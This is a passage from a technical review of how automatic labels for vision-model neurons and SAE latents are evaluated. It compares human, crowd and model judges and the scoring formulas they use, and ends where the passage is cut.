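| BERTScore | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks first among the real methods on two measures but last on the third, MPNet, which completely reverses the order. The constant label "depictions" scored highest even though the researchers had kept only neurons on which people partly agreed.

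Describe-and-Dissect's labels also match human descriptions about as well as people's descriptions match each other on BERTScore, and slightly less well on CLIP similarity. But the researchers had selected neurons whose human descriptions had high CLIP similarity to each other, which inflates the human CLIP score. The results therefore don't show whether Describe-and-Dissect writes better or worse labels than people, and no one checked either set against images.

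### MAIA and human experts

Shaham and colleagues ran a stronger comparison. They recruited eight interpretability researchers and gave them the same instructions and tools as MAIA. Unlike the crowd workers behind MILANNOTATIONS, these experts ran experiments. They labelled 25 neurons from each of three networks, with one expert per neuron. A neuron typically took seven rounds of experiments, though the hardest took as many as 39.

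The main test was automated. GPT-4 used the labels from MAIA, MILAN and the experts to write 42 image descriptions per neuron. Half described images that should activate the neuron according to one of the labels. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven descriptions that fit best and the seven that fit worst. DALL-E 3, an image generator, then made images from the descriptions. If a label is good, the images from its best-fitting descriptions should strongly activate the neuron.

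In an appendix, Shaham and colleagues report a second test with human judges. Participants read a neuron's label and chose which of four sets of photographs would activate the neuron. Three of the sets were random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten people answered each question. The table gives the average activation in the machine-judged test and the percentage of correct choices in the human-judged one, for the same number of neurons per network.

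| Network | Activation, MAIA | Activation, experts | Correct, MILAN | Correct, MAIA | Correct, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.56 | 4.15 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 3.62 | 3.29 | 57.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| DINO | 1.98 | 1.97 | 48.0 | 67.4 | 81.2 |

The activation results are mixed, and Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA's descriptions are comparable to those of experts. However, the experts' average of 1.97 for DINO may be too low. They labelled a quarter of the neurons in each layer, and weighting the published layer averages accordingly gives about 2.75. The averages also depend heavily on a few neurons with large activations. In one DINO layer, the experts' labels led to an average activation of 8.64, while no other layer exceeded 2.58.

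When people were the judges, expert labels did better on all three networks, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The gap was largest for DINO, at almost 14 points. For CLIP, it was only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance with 250 answers per method. Each of the 25 neurons tested per network had only one expert label, so a few unusually good or bad labels could change the results.

This is the closest of these comparisons to the 2020 describability test, because people used the labels to pick out real photographs. In the 2020 test, which also used randomly chosen wrong answers, human descriptions beat automatic ones by only about one point. The gap may be larger here because the experts ran experiments, or because neurons are harder to describe than clusters. The 2020 scores were also mostly above 90%, which left little room for one kind of description to do better than the other.

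A third comparison used 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew. They built each neuron from an object detector that responds to a chosen concept, such as "stripes", or to a combination, such as a dog only when there is also a leash. Crowd workers chose which of two descriptions better matched the correct label. They preferred MAIA's description to the experts' 53% of the time, and the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time. But an artificial neuron always has a correct label in plain words, because the researchers start from one. Real neurons may respond to patterns that are hard to name, and the detector couldn't imitate some of these, such as the wheel-and-spoke shape that flowers share with bicycle tyres.

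These results are from 2024, and GPT-4V is now several generations old. With DALL-E 3 in place of its original image generator, MAIA's activation score rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, exceeding the experts' scores on both models, but it fell slightly on DINO. Some of the gain may come from using the same generator to develop and test the labels. Shaham and colleagues report the human-judged test only for the original comparison, so we don't know whether people would also find the new labels more useful than the experts'.

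## Whether a label fits all of a feature's activations

Most of the tests described so far check a label against the images that activate a feature most strongly, sometimes alongside largely unrelated random images. A label can do well on these tests and still be too broad, like "grass" for the neuron that fires only on grass near animals, or too narrow, missing other things that activate the feature more weakly.

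### Below the top images

Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snowmobiles and less strongly to dog-like animals, so a label based only on its strongest activations is too narrow. Another neuron in the same layer responds to birds at every activation strength, but the kind of bird varies with the strength. They also measured how much each image contributes to a neuron's effect on the network's predictions. The top 100 images, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5% of the total, the top tenth of the dataset for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

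The measure adds up the size of every change in the predictions, whatever its direction, so thousands of tiny changes on weakly activating images can outweigh a few large ones. The result shows that the top images are a small part of what a neuron does, but the rest may have no meaning that anyone could put into words.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into ranges and looked for the best-fitting combination of concepts in each range. The labels changed with the range, and the highest and lowest activations tended to get different categories of label. A researcher who looks only at activations above one high threshold might therefore judge a unit uninterpretable even though its lower activations are easy to interpret.

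Mid-level activations can also reveal what a network has learned to associate with a class. For example, a classifier's output for "boat" might be moderately high for images of empty water, while its highest values all come from images of boats. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) reports associations in a synthetic dataset that were detectable from mid-level activations but not from maximal ones.

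### Recall, precision and the correlation score

Researchers score a label over the feature's whole range of activations by treating it as a prediction that the feature will be active on images that fit the label and inactive on the rest. This gives two simple measures.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active images that fit the label}}{\text{all active images}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active images that fit the label}}{\text{all images that fit the label}}$$

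A label with low recall misses part of what activates the feature, while one with low precision covers images that don't activate it. Zhou and colleagues used "precision" for what is called recall here, because they treated the feature as a detector of the concept rather than the label as a prediction about the feature.

The correlation score uses the activations themselves, so nobody has to decide where "active" begins:

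$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the image fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are the averages and standard deviations over all $n$ images. A score of 1 means the activations rise and fall exactly with the label, and 0 means no linear relationship.

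Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 photographs. Of these, 100 show grass near animals, including 40 that show sheep, and 300 show grass without animals. The grass neuron is equally active on the 100 photographs of grass near animals and inactive on all the others.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass near sheep" | 40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
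| "grass near animals" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "grass" | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Recall gives "grass" the same perfect score as the correct label, and precision does the same for "grass near sheep". Only the correlation score ranks the correct label above all the others.

Real activations vary in strength, so even a correct label usually scores below 1. If half of the 100 photographs that activate the feature did so twice as strongly as the other half, the label "grass near animals" would score 0.95.

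### Why rating top images measures only recall

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 existing methods for evaluating labels share one structure. Each method compares two lists, one of the feature's activation on each image and one of whether each image fits the label. The second list may come from crowd workers, existing annotations, a model, or the prompts used to generate the images. The methods also differ in which images they use, whether they work with whole images or single pixels, and how they calculate a score from the two lists.

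In the most common kind of crowd study, people judge whether a label describes a feature's top images. The score is recall, the share of active images that the label fits. People see no inactive images, so a label isn't penalized for fitting too many of those. Both "grass" and "picture" would get a perfect score for the grass neuron. The workers who preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels also judged only the top ten images, so Oikarinen and colleagues class that study as an approximate measure of recall.

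The describability test of 2020 has the same structure, although it uses images from outside the cluster. Its expected score was $(1 + r - q)/2$, where $r$ and $q$ are the shares of the cluster's images and of the wrong answers that fit the description. With random wrong answers, this is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive images. For the grass neuron, "grass" fits all the active photographs and 300 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so readers would choose correctly 98.5% of the time. The correlation score for the same label is 0.49.

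### Two sanity checks for scoring formulas

Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to find out which formulas can detect a bad label. They took neurons whose best label was known and introduced errors into the list of images that fit that label.

The missing labels test removes a random half of the images from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the list by adding random images, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound formula should give either altered list a lower score than the original. To pass, the score had to drop by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

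The researchers ran the checks on vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table covers some of the 18 formulas and gives the percentage of real neurons for which each formula's score dropped.

| Formula | An example of its use | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Crowd ratings of top images | 98.7 | 0.0 |
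| Precision | Some tests with generated images | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC | Roughly, the image-choice test of Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Inverse AUC | INVERT | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in average activation | Roughly, MAIA's test with generated images | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Correlation on top and random images | Labels for language-model neurons | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation on all images | Linear Explanations | 99.4 | 99.9 |
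| Overlap (IoU) | Network Dissection | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| $F_1$ | Klotz and colleagues' study of SAEs | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only five formulas clearly passed: correlation, IoU, $F_1$, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. CLIP-Dissect's formula passed with some settings and failed with others. Precision drops about half the time in the missing labels test because removing images at random is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

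Most of the failures occur because features are rare. If a feature is active on one image in 1,000, doubling the list of images that fit a perfect label adds only about one in every 1,000 inactive images. AUC and balanced accuracy hardly change, because both use the share of inactive images that fit the label, and there are 999 inactive images for every active one. The correlation score falls from 1 to about 0.71 however rare the feature is. Laina and colleagues' clusters each held about one image in 3,000 on average, so a description that covered twice as many images as it should would have lowered describability by only about 0.02 percentage points.

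Rarity causes the opposite problem for INVERT. The label "grass near sheep" scores 0.997 for the grass neuron even though it misses 60 of the 100 photographs that activate the neuron. Those 60 are a tiny share of the images that don't fit the label, so they barely lower the score. This helps explain why INVERT's labels were so narrow until Bykov and colleagues required minimum coverage.

Tests with generated images have a related weakness. A researcher generates pictures of, for example, "grass near sheep" and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. All the ordinary photographs count as not fitting the label, even those that show grass near sheep, so the list of fitting images is incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such studies mostly use formulas whose scores aren't affected by such omissions. These formulas also can't penalise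 a label for being too narrow.

Random additions only crudely imitate real mistakes, such as writing "animal" for "dog". When the researchers used broader and narrower ImageNet categories instead, the same formulas passed. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable formula. For example, cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation ruined its scores on one set of bird-concept neurons, even though this doesn't change which images activate a feature most.

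In a separate comparison, the researchers scored every pairing of a neuron and a candidate label, mostly for neurons in a model's last layer, and measured how well each formula ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while recall reached 0.67. Neurons in earlier layers may behave differently, so the ranking of the formulas that passed is less certain than the finding that the others failed.

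Oikarinen and colleagues also reject scoring a label by its similarity to a "correct" human one, which is how the MILAN tests work. Many neurons respond to several things or to patterns with no name, so a single correct label may not exist. They knew of no human study that had used a formula passing both checks.

### A crowd study that covers the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations*, from the same research group, fills this gap. The researchers picked 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Five automatic methods labelled every neuron: CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. Each label had to be a single concept, so Linear Explanations could not use weighted sums of concepts and INVERT could not use logical combinations of them.

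Crowd workers saw a label, such as "ground beetle", and 15 images. They selected every image that contained what the label named, rather than judging how well the label summarised a group. The instructions told them to look up any term they didn't know. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' selections and the neuron's activations.

The probing dataset has 50,000 images. At $0.004 per judgement and three workers per image, checking one label against all of them would cost $600, or $600,000 for the study's 1,000 labels. The researchers instead checked each label against 180 images, for a total of $2,160.

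### Importance sampling

A random sample of 180 images would usually miss a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain it, about five in six such samples won't include any of them.

The correlation score is an average over images, and some images contribute far more to it than others. The largest contributions tend to come from images that activate the neuron strongly and also contain the concept. Importance sampling draws these images more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much in the average.

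Nobody knows before the study which images contain the concept, so the researchers used SigLIP to guess. They drew images according to

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x),$$

where $p$ gives every image the same chance and $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ favours images on which the activation and SigLIP's estimate are both far from average. Each image's contribution is then multiplied by $p(x)/q(x)$. Because a fifth of the probability is always spread evenly, every image has some chance of selection, and none can count more than five times its normal weight.

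The top-and-random method in the table of sanity checks lacks this reweighting. It also oversamples strongly activating images but treats the result as an ordinary sample, so its score behaves much like recall.

With the correction, SigLIP's wrong guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Beyond Top Activations* includes a simulation of this effect with 180 images per neuron. For concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly, the average error in the estimated score fell from 68% with random sampling to 9%. For concepts that it detects barely better than chance, the error was still 27%.

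### Correcting for workers' mistakes

The researchers compared workers' answers with known ImageNet labels and estimated an error rate of 23%. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images and one worker judges every image. The worker would correctly mark about 39 of the 50, but would also wrongly mark about 11,500 of the others. A perfect label for a neuron that fires on exactly those 50 images would then score 0.04 instead of 1.

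A majority vote of three workers lowers the error rate to about 13% if their mistakes are independent. That still leaves about 6,700 false marks, and the perfect label scores 0.07.

The researchers instead calculated the probability that the concept is really present, given the votes. If $\pi$ is the probability before anyone votes, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $y$ of $m$ workers say yes, then

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}.$$

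The starting probability, or prior, makes a large difference. The table uses an error rate of 23%.

| "Yes" votes out of three | Prior of 0.05 | Prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

With a prior of 0.05, the concept is probably absent from an image even if two of three votes are "yes". So few images contain a rare concept that mistaken "yes" votes outnumber correct ones.

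The researchers analysed the votes with two priors. One was uniform, at 0.05 for every image. The other was SigLIP's estimate for each image, which made the result depend on a model as well as on human judgement. If SigLIP's estimate is 0.9 and two of three workers say that the concept is absent, the formula still gives a probability of 0.73 that it is present.

### Which labels scored best

The table gives average correlation scores for the 100 neurons in each network.

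| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. It also had the highest average in an earlier version of the study, from 2025, which used 90 images per label and two workers per image, and cost $720. Averaged over both networks and both priors, Linear Explanations scored 0.195, CLIP-Dissect 0.160, and the other three about 0.12.

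The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends heavily on the prior. With SigLIP's prior, it beats CLIP-Dissect by an average of 0.067. With the uniform prior, the gap shrinks to 0.016 and is not statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16), though its lead over each of the other three methods remains significant. SigLIP also supplied the concept estimates from which Linear Explanations built its labels, so an error in SigLIP's estimates can affect both the label and the answer treated as correct.

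The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but SigLIP 2 is a newer version of the same model and may share many of its mistakes. They also ran a more independent check, without human ratings or a SigLIP prior. For each class in three other image collections, they found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label best matched the class name and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, though on Places365 it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. There is fairly strong evidence that Linear Explanations outperforms INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect could be small.

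The lower places are less stable. On ViT-B-16, MAIA is last with the uniform prior and third with SigLIP's.

### Why the language-model methods did not win

The two language-model methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, were also by far the slowest. The researchers estimated that labeling a whole ResNet-50 layer takes roughly 255 hours with MAIA and 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect, compared with five minutes with CLIP-Dissect.

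The paper suggests two reasons for the language-model methods' poor scores. Both methods concentrate on strongly activating images, so their labels are often too specific to describe the lower activations. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range. The language-model labels also varied more in quality. MAIA wrote the best label for one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for others it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a worker could look for in an image.

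MAIA used GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B, both language models from 2024. Stronger models might write more consistent labels, but labels based only on the top images would still be too narrow. The researchers expect both methods to do better on SAE latents, whose top images should be more representative of the rest.

Even the winning scores are low, partly because some neurons respond to unrelated things. One in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on ibex and mountain goats. Noise in the ratings probably lowers the scores as well. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for ViT-B-16 labels. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated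 images for ten neurons in a trial. Careless answers and unclear labels both contribute to the difference, and workers without specialist knowledge may also favour simple labels over more technical ones.

The study had people rate automatic labels but included no human-written ones. MILAN, which learned to imitate human descriptions, scored lowest for both networks in an automatic screening and didn't advance to the crowd study. That result is weak evidence of what people would write for these neurons, especially if they could see images from the whole range of activations instead of the top 15. At $2.16 per label, rating one human-written label for each of the 200 neurons would have added about $430 to the cost.

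## Letting a model judge the label

Rating one label cost $2.16 in the crowd study *Beyond Top Activations*. At that price, rating one label for each of the 12,288 latents in an SAE that Chiaburu and colleagues trained would cost about $26,500. Researchers who need scores on this scale use a model to judge the labels. The model can generate images of what the label names, estimate how well existing photographs fit the label, or use the label to predict the feature's activations.

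### Drawing the label

To score the label "submarine", Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, have the image generator Stable Diffusion XL make 50 pictures from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of submarine". They run the studied network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, then compare the neuron's activations. If $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are the activations on the generated pictures and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ those on the control photographs, the two scores are

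$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b}-\bar{a}}{\sigma_a}.$$

The AUC means the same as in INVERT, with 0.5 indicating chance. MAD, the mean activation difference, measures how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on neurons in the last layer of four classifiers, where the class name is the correct label. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing it from a nearly correct one.

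Suppose the grass neuron is active on 1% of the control photographs, and inactive images rank in random order below the active ones. Every generated picture of "grass near animals" activates the neuron, so that label scores 0.995. If only a tenth of the generated pictures of "grass" include an animal, "grass" scores about 0.55. CoSy detects that "grass" is too broad because the generator draws typical grass. Like other tests with generated images, it doesn't detect when a label is too narrow, so "grass near sheep" also scores 0.995.

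A label can also score low because the generator draws it badly. MILAN's average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65 on the six networks in the benchmark, close to chance. Its labels included "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to draw even when they describe a neuron correctly. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable in the first place, but a person can easily understand "white areas". The same problem may help explain why every method scored lower in the early layers of ResNet-18, where neurons tend to respond to simple patterns instead of objects.

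### Estimating fit with SigLIP

Existing photographs avoid the need to draw anything. Oikarinen and Weng proposed a score, which *LINE* also reports, that uses SigLIP to calculate the similarity $s_t(x)$ between a label $t$ and every image $x$ in a dataset. The score is the correlation between these similarities and the neuron's activations:

$$\rho_t = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(a(x),\, s_t(x)\bigr).$$

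This method calculates the correlation score with a model's estimate in place of a yes-or-no judgement. It takes little compute because SigLIP processes the images only once, and each new label then requires only one new text vector. The crowd study is somewhat reassuring, because Linear Explanations came first with or without SigLIP's estimates in the analysis.

The scores are often very low, and a bad label is only one possible reason. Suppose a neuron fires equally on a share $p$ of the images, the label fits exactly those images, and SigLIP's similarities are $d$ standard deviations higher for them, with the same spread in both groups. The correlation is then

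$$\rho = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2p(1-p)}}.$$

With $d = 3$, an image that fits the label gets a higher similarity than a random image that doesn't 98% of the time. But the correlation is only 0.29 if the neuron fires on one image in 100, and 0.09 if it fires on one in 1,000, because most of the variation in similarity is among the many images that don't fit the label. A perfect label and a good judge can therefore produce a score of 0.09. Scores are useful for comparing labels for the same neurons, but the absolute score is weak evidence of how good a label is.

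The scores also depend on which differences the judge model can detect. If SigLIP rates an empty football pitch almost as similar to "grass near animals" as a sheep in a meadow, the two candidate labels for the grass neuron will get nearly the same score.

### Predicting activations from the label

OpenAI researchers introduced a method called simulation in 2023 to score labels for neurons in language models. A language model gets a label and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each word. If the predictions follow the true activations, the label must have conveyed something about the neuron.

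To turn images into text, Chiaburu and colleagues cut each one into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. For each SAE latent, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave a language model from Google's Gemma family the patch captions for five of these images, along with the latent's activation on each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it generate a one-sentence label.

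The same model then acted as the simulator. It received the label and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones, and predicted the activation on all 160 patches. With $a_{st}$ for the true activation on patch $t$ of image $s$, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ for the predicted one, the latent's score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

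One latent from an SAE trained on bird photographs got the label "green vegetation", with some detail about leaves and grass, and scored 0.76. The simulator predicted 9 for a patch of tall grass where the true activation was 5, but the score is a correlation, which doesn't penalise predictions that are consistently too high. Gemma wrote the label from patches that included a cloudy blue sky with an activation of 6, as high as a leaf's, but the label doesn't cover sky. The latent may respond to backgrounds in general, and a score of 0.76 is evidently not high enough to rule that out.

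Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE type, studied network and dataset. A latent can score low without being hard to interpret, because the captioner, the label writer and the simulator can each lose information. The average rose from 0.20 with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.33 with a four-billion-parameter one, but was still 0.33 with 26 billion parameters. The captions may be limiting the scores. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that recent vision-language models could do the whole task from the images themselves.

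### A survey of 16 people

To see whether the scores agree with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues ran a survey on two latents, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants looked at five example images with the activations printed on the patches and described what the latent responded to. They then predicted the activation on every patch of ten new images as low, medium or high. This took 25 minutes on average. The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants who had given a usable description.

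Six of the 20 test images had no activation at all, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. On the remaining 14, the model's score for an image correlated with the human score at 0.62. The 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation into a number with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.62}{1-0.62} \approx 0.73, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{14-3}} \approx 0.30.$$

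Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a range of 0.13 to 0.87, from almost no relationship to a very close one. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats the images as independent, when they come from only two latents.

The survey suggests that the same images are easy or hard for Gemma and for people, at least for features with an obvious name. Researchers mainly use the score to rank features, but the survey can't show that it ranks them as people would. Both Gemma and the participants did better on water than on branches, but two random rankings of these two features would agree half the time.

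Gemma also beat the average participant on both latents, even though it worked from captions and the participants saw the pictures. It scored 0.66 to their 0.51 on branches and 0.88 to their 0.63 on water. But participants varied a lot, and one who was a standard deviation above average would have matched Gemma on branches and beaten it on water, with a score of about 0.94.

This doesn't mean that Gemma wrote better labels, because Gemma and the participants each made predictions from their own descriptions, so the writer and the judge changed together. Most participants had correctly identified branches and water, much as Gemma had, so the gap probably has more to do with predicting activations patch by patch, which participants found harder. The wording did seem to matter on the six images without any activation. The seven of 16 participants who got all or nearly all of those right had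 written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The researchers could have separated the two roles by having people and Gemma predict from each other's labels.

### Measures that don't agree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the simulation score with six common measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE rebuilds the original activations and how few latents are active at a time. The simulation score wasn't strongly correlated with any of them. Of the 21 pairs among the seven measures, only three had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those went in the opposite direction from what SAE theory predicts. For instance, SAEs with sparser activity should have latents that point in clearly different directions, but in this study they had more near-duplicates.

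That includes the monosemanticity score, the measure from Pach and colleagues of how alike a latent's activating images are. In the form that Chiaburu and colleagues used, it is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} a_i\,a_j\,S_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$. The formula divides by the number of all pairs of images, active or not. A latent that fires only on 1% of the images can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. The sparsest type of SAE did have the lowest monosemanticity score for every network and dataset, while its simulation score was the highest in six of nine cases. At least part of the disagreement may thus come from how rare the latents are and not from how easy they are to understand.

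Because the measures disagree, a researcher can't pick one for convenience and expect the others to give the same result. There is too little human data to tell which one to trust.

### When people and machines need different captions

The main reason to be careful with machine judges comes from an experiment on captions of single images. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used sets of ten frames from the same video scene, most of them nearly identical. The judge read a caption and had to pick the frame it described, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

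People had written one set of captions while looking at all ten frames. The other set came from ClipCap, a captioning network that was given only the target frame. A CLIP model judged each caption by choosing the frame whose vector best matched the caption's. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on 1,044 sets of frames.

| Judge | Human captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3 | 12.8 |
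| CLIP | 16.3 | 50.0 |

People learned almost nothing from the machine captions, but those captions helped CLIP far more than the human captions did. If CLIP had been the only judge, ClipCap would have appeared to write better captions than people.

CLIP's 50.0% with machine captions comes from how the researchers chose the items. They took all 522 sets on which CLIP had succeeded with those captions and added 522 on which it had failed. On the full collection of 1,872 sets, CLIP was right 27.9% of the time with machine captions and 17.4% with human ones, a much smaller gap. The selection can't explain why people did so badly with machine captions. If anything, it should have helped them, because it overrepresented captions that had worked for CLIP.

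CLIP has trouble with human captions partly because its training hadn't prepared it for their style. The people who wrote them knew which frames they had to exclude, so they mentioned small details, such as a barely visible backpack, and used negations and words like "left" and "right".

CLIP's success with machine captions is stranger, since they include ones like "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". When Dessì and colleagues kept only the target and the two closest frames, CLIP still chose the target 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ClipCap also tends to change its caption from one frame to the next, even when the difference is hard to see. It builds its captions from the output of a CLIP image encoder, so they may contain information from that encoder that a related model can use but a person can't. The researchers couldn't establish how this works, and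 they tested only one captioner and one judge.

Both systems date from 2021, so the 12.8% is surely out of date as an estimate of what people can learn from machine captions. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that recent models describe photographs about as well as the best human writers. But better captions don't guarantee that a machine judge now ranks them as people would. The 2024 evaluation of MAIA gives some reason for doubt, since the experts' labels consistently outscored MAIA's only when people were the judges. However, the human and automated tests also differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the judge. A crossed experiment like the one from 2022 could isolate it, using feature labels and current models.

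### When the writer and the judge use the same generator

LINE and CoSy both test labels on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. For any one neuron, the control average and standard deviation in the MAD formula are fixed, so the label with the highest MAD is the one with the highest average activation on generated pictures, which is also LINE's criterion for choosing a label.

The table shows LINE's results, averaged over six networks with 100 neurons each. It includes a version that finds labels with a different generator, FLUX, and a version without the loop, which keeps the best label from the starting list. The last column is the correlation with SigLIP's estimates on natural photographs.

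| Method | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | SigLIP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE without the loop | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Rare features can produce a contrast like that between an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.047 even with perfect labels, so the differences between rows are more informative. Changing the generator lowers LINE's AUC by 0.02 and its correlation by almost nothing, so sharing Stable Diffusion XL with the benchmark gives it a real but small advantage. The loop raises the AUC by 0.05 and the correlation by only 0.002. On three of the six networks, the labels from the starting list correlate better than the final ones. Most of the loop's gain therefore appears only in the AUC, which rewards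 what the loop maximises.

LINE still has the highest correlation overall, so its labels are good for more than generating pictures that excite neurons. But it leads Describe-and-Dissect only narrowly, and it comes second on the two networks trained on Places365. Describe-and-Dissect ranks last on AUC but second on correlation, even though a bug affected its results on two of the other networks.

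LINE benefits from matching its judge, and INVERT may too. INVERT chooses labels by their AUC on natural photographs, and Kopf and colleagues warn that this may have helped it to the top of their own AUC ranking. In that ranking, INVERT scored 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.88 and 0.87 in LINE's tests. The two studies used different neurons and different word lists. Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's list, while LINE's tests left such additions out. LINE's lead of about 0.1 on ResNet-50 is roughly as large as the difference in the other methods' scores between the two studies.

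Using a judge from another model family, such as SigLIP for labels found with Stable Diffusion XL, reduces this kind of overlap. Checking labels against published human explanations is also risky, because the model may have memorised those explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a study of language models, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

### Good scores without reading the label

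The way researchers build a test can also give away its answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such giveaways in popular tests of labels for language-model features. In one, called fuzzing, a language model gets a label and a text snippet with some words marked, and has to decide whether the marked words fit the label.

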